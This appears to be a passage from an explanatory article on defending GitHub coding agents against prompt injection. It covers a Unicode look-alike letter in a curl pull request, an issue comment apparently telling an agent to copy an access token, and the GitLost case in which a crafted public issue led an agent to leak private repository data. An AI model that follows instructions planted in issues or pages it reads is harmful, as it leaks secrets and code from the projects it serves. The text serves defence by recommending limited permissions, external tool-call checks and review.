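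An incident at curl, a widely used program for transferring data, suggests that people can miss a harmful instruction even when the text is visible. A contributor submitted a pull request that tidied up a set of scripts and replaced a letter in one web address with a different Unicode character that looked the same. Such a substitution can send a program to a different site. No human reviewer noticed the change, and neither did the project's automated checks. GitHub's comparison view can mark such a line as changed, but the old and new versions look identical to a person.

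This is only one test, but it shows that experienced reviewers can look at a harmful change and approve it. It doesn't show that maintainers would overlook the comment in issue 28575 if GitHub displayed it, because a single letter in a large cleanup is much harder to spot than a paragraph telling an agent to copy an access token. Microsoft (2024) published a developer's guess that most people who see a reported change with no visible difference will assume the tool has a bug, which fits what happened at curl.

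The curl project responded with an automated check of every file in its repository. The check rejects non-ASCII characters, except for a small allowed set and those in a few specific files. Software is better suited to this task than human reviewers because it compares the stored character codes rather than the shapes on the screen. An agent that worked only from screenshots would lose that advantage and could miss the same letter the reviewers missed.

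Showing maintainers the hidden instructions would probably help most against crude ones. Attackers who expected a maintainer to read their text would have to disguise it as part of a bug report. Some would manage this, but it would take more work, and the model might be less likely to follow the disguised instructions.

People also review less carefully when they have to approve things repeatedly. Khan expects that some developers will tire of approving the automated jobs that check Copilot's work and write software to approve them instead. The review of the original issue would then be the only one left. A maintainer may read one short issue a week closely but is unlikely to read the fiftieth preview of the day as carefully.

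### Limiting what the agent can do

Many defenders reply that an agent's permissions matter more than whether anyone reviews the text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says, "An agent that cannot send email cannot be hijacked into sending email." This protection doesn't depend on how the attacker hid the instruction, whether a maintainer checked for it, or which model the project uses.

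In *GitLost*, Levi describes how a crafted issue in an organization's public repository led an agent running in GitHub Agentic Workflows to leak data from the organization's private repositories. If the agent had been able to read only the public repository, it could not have leaked any private data, even if the model had followed every instruction in the issue.

Nakibly and Babo recommend setting each workflow's token permissions explicitly and keeping secrets and cloud credentials out of any job that an outsider's issue or comment can start. They also advise against giving an agent shell access it doesn't need and against relying on a model's verdict alone to pass a security gate.

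The limits have to be outside the model, because a limit written only in the system prompt would be much weaker. In the test with the bin collection page, Saxton's agents answered the question correctly and ignored the four instructions that reached them. Saxton still doesn't rely on agents ignoring such instructions, because the next page will have different wording. A separate program checks every tool call. Once an agent has read a web page, the program spends the rest of that session blocking any call that would write, send or run something.

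On GitHub, the same rule would prevent a triage agent from labelling an issue it had just read. A project can solve this by letting the agent only propose a label, which an ordinary program then applies if it is on a list of permitted labels. Exceptions to an agent's restrictions also need checking. GitHub puts its Copilot coding agent behind a firewall, but according to its November 2025 rules, connections made through the Model Context Protocol bypass it automatically. A maintainer who adds a connector should therefore check what it can send and where.

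Permissions can't prevent an agent from misusing a power that its job requires, such as writing code. Reviewing the agent's output helps here, because the reviewer may find a backdoor without seeing the instruction that caused it.

GitHub requires a person to review and merge the Copilot cloud agent's pull requests, and the person who asked for a pull request cannot approve it. In projects that require approvals, someone else must therefore review the work. The curl reviewers missed the substituted letter in this kind of review, so automated checks are also needed.

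Reviewing what an agent will read is worthwhile even when the agent has tight permissions. A review can stop a harmful run before it starts, and it lets maintainers delete hidden instructions before an agent with more access reads them.
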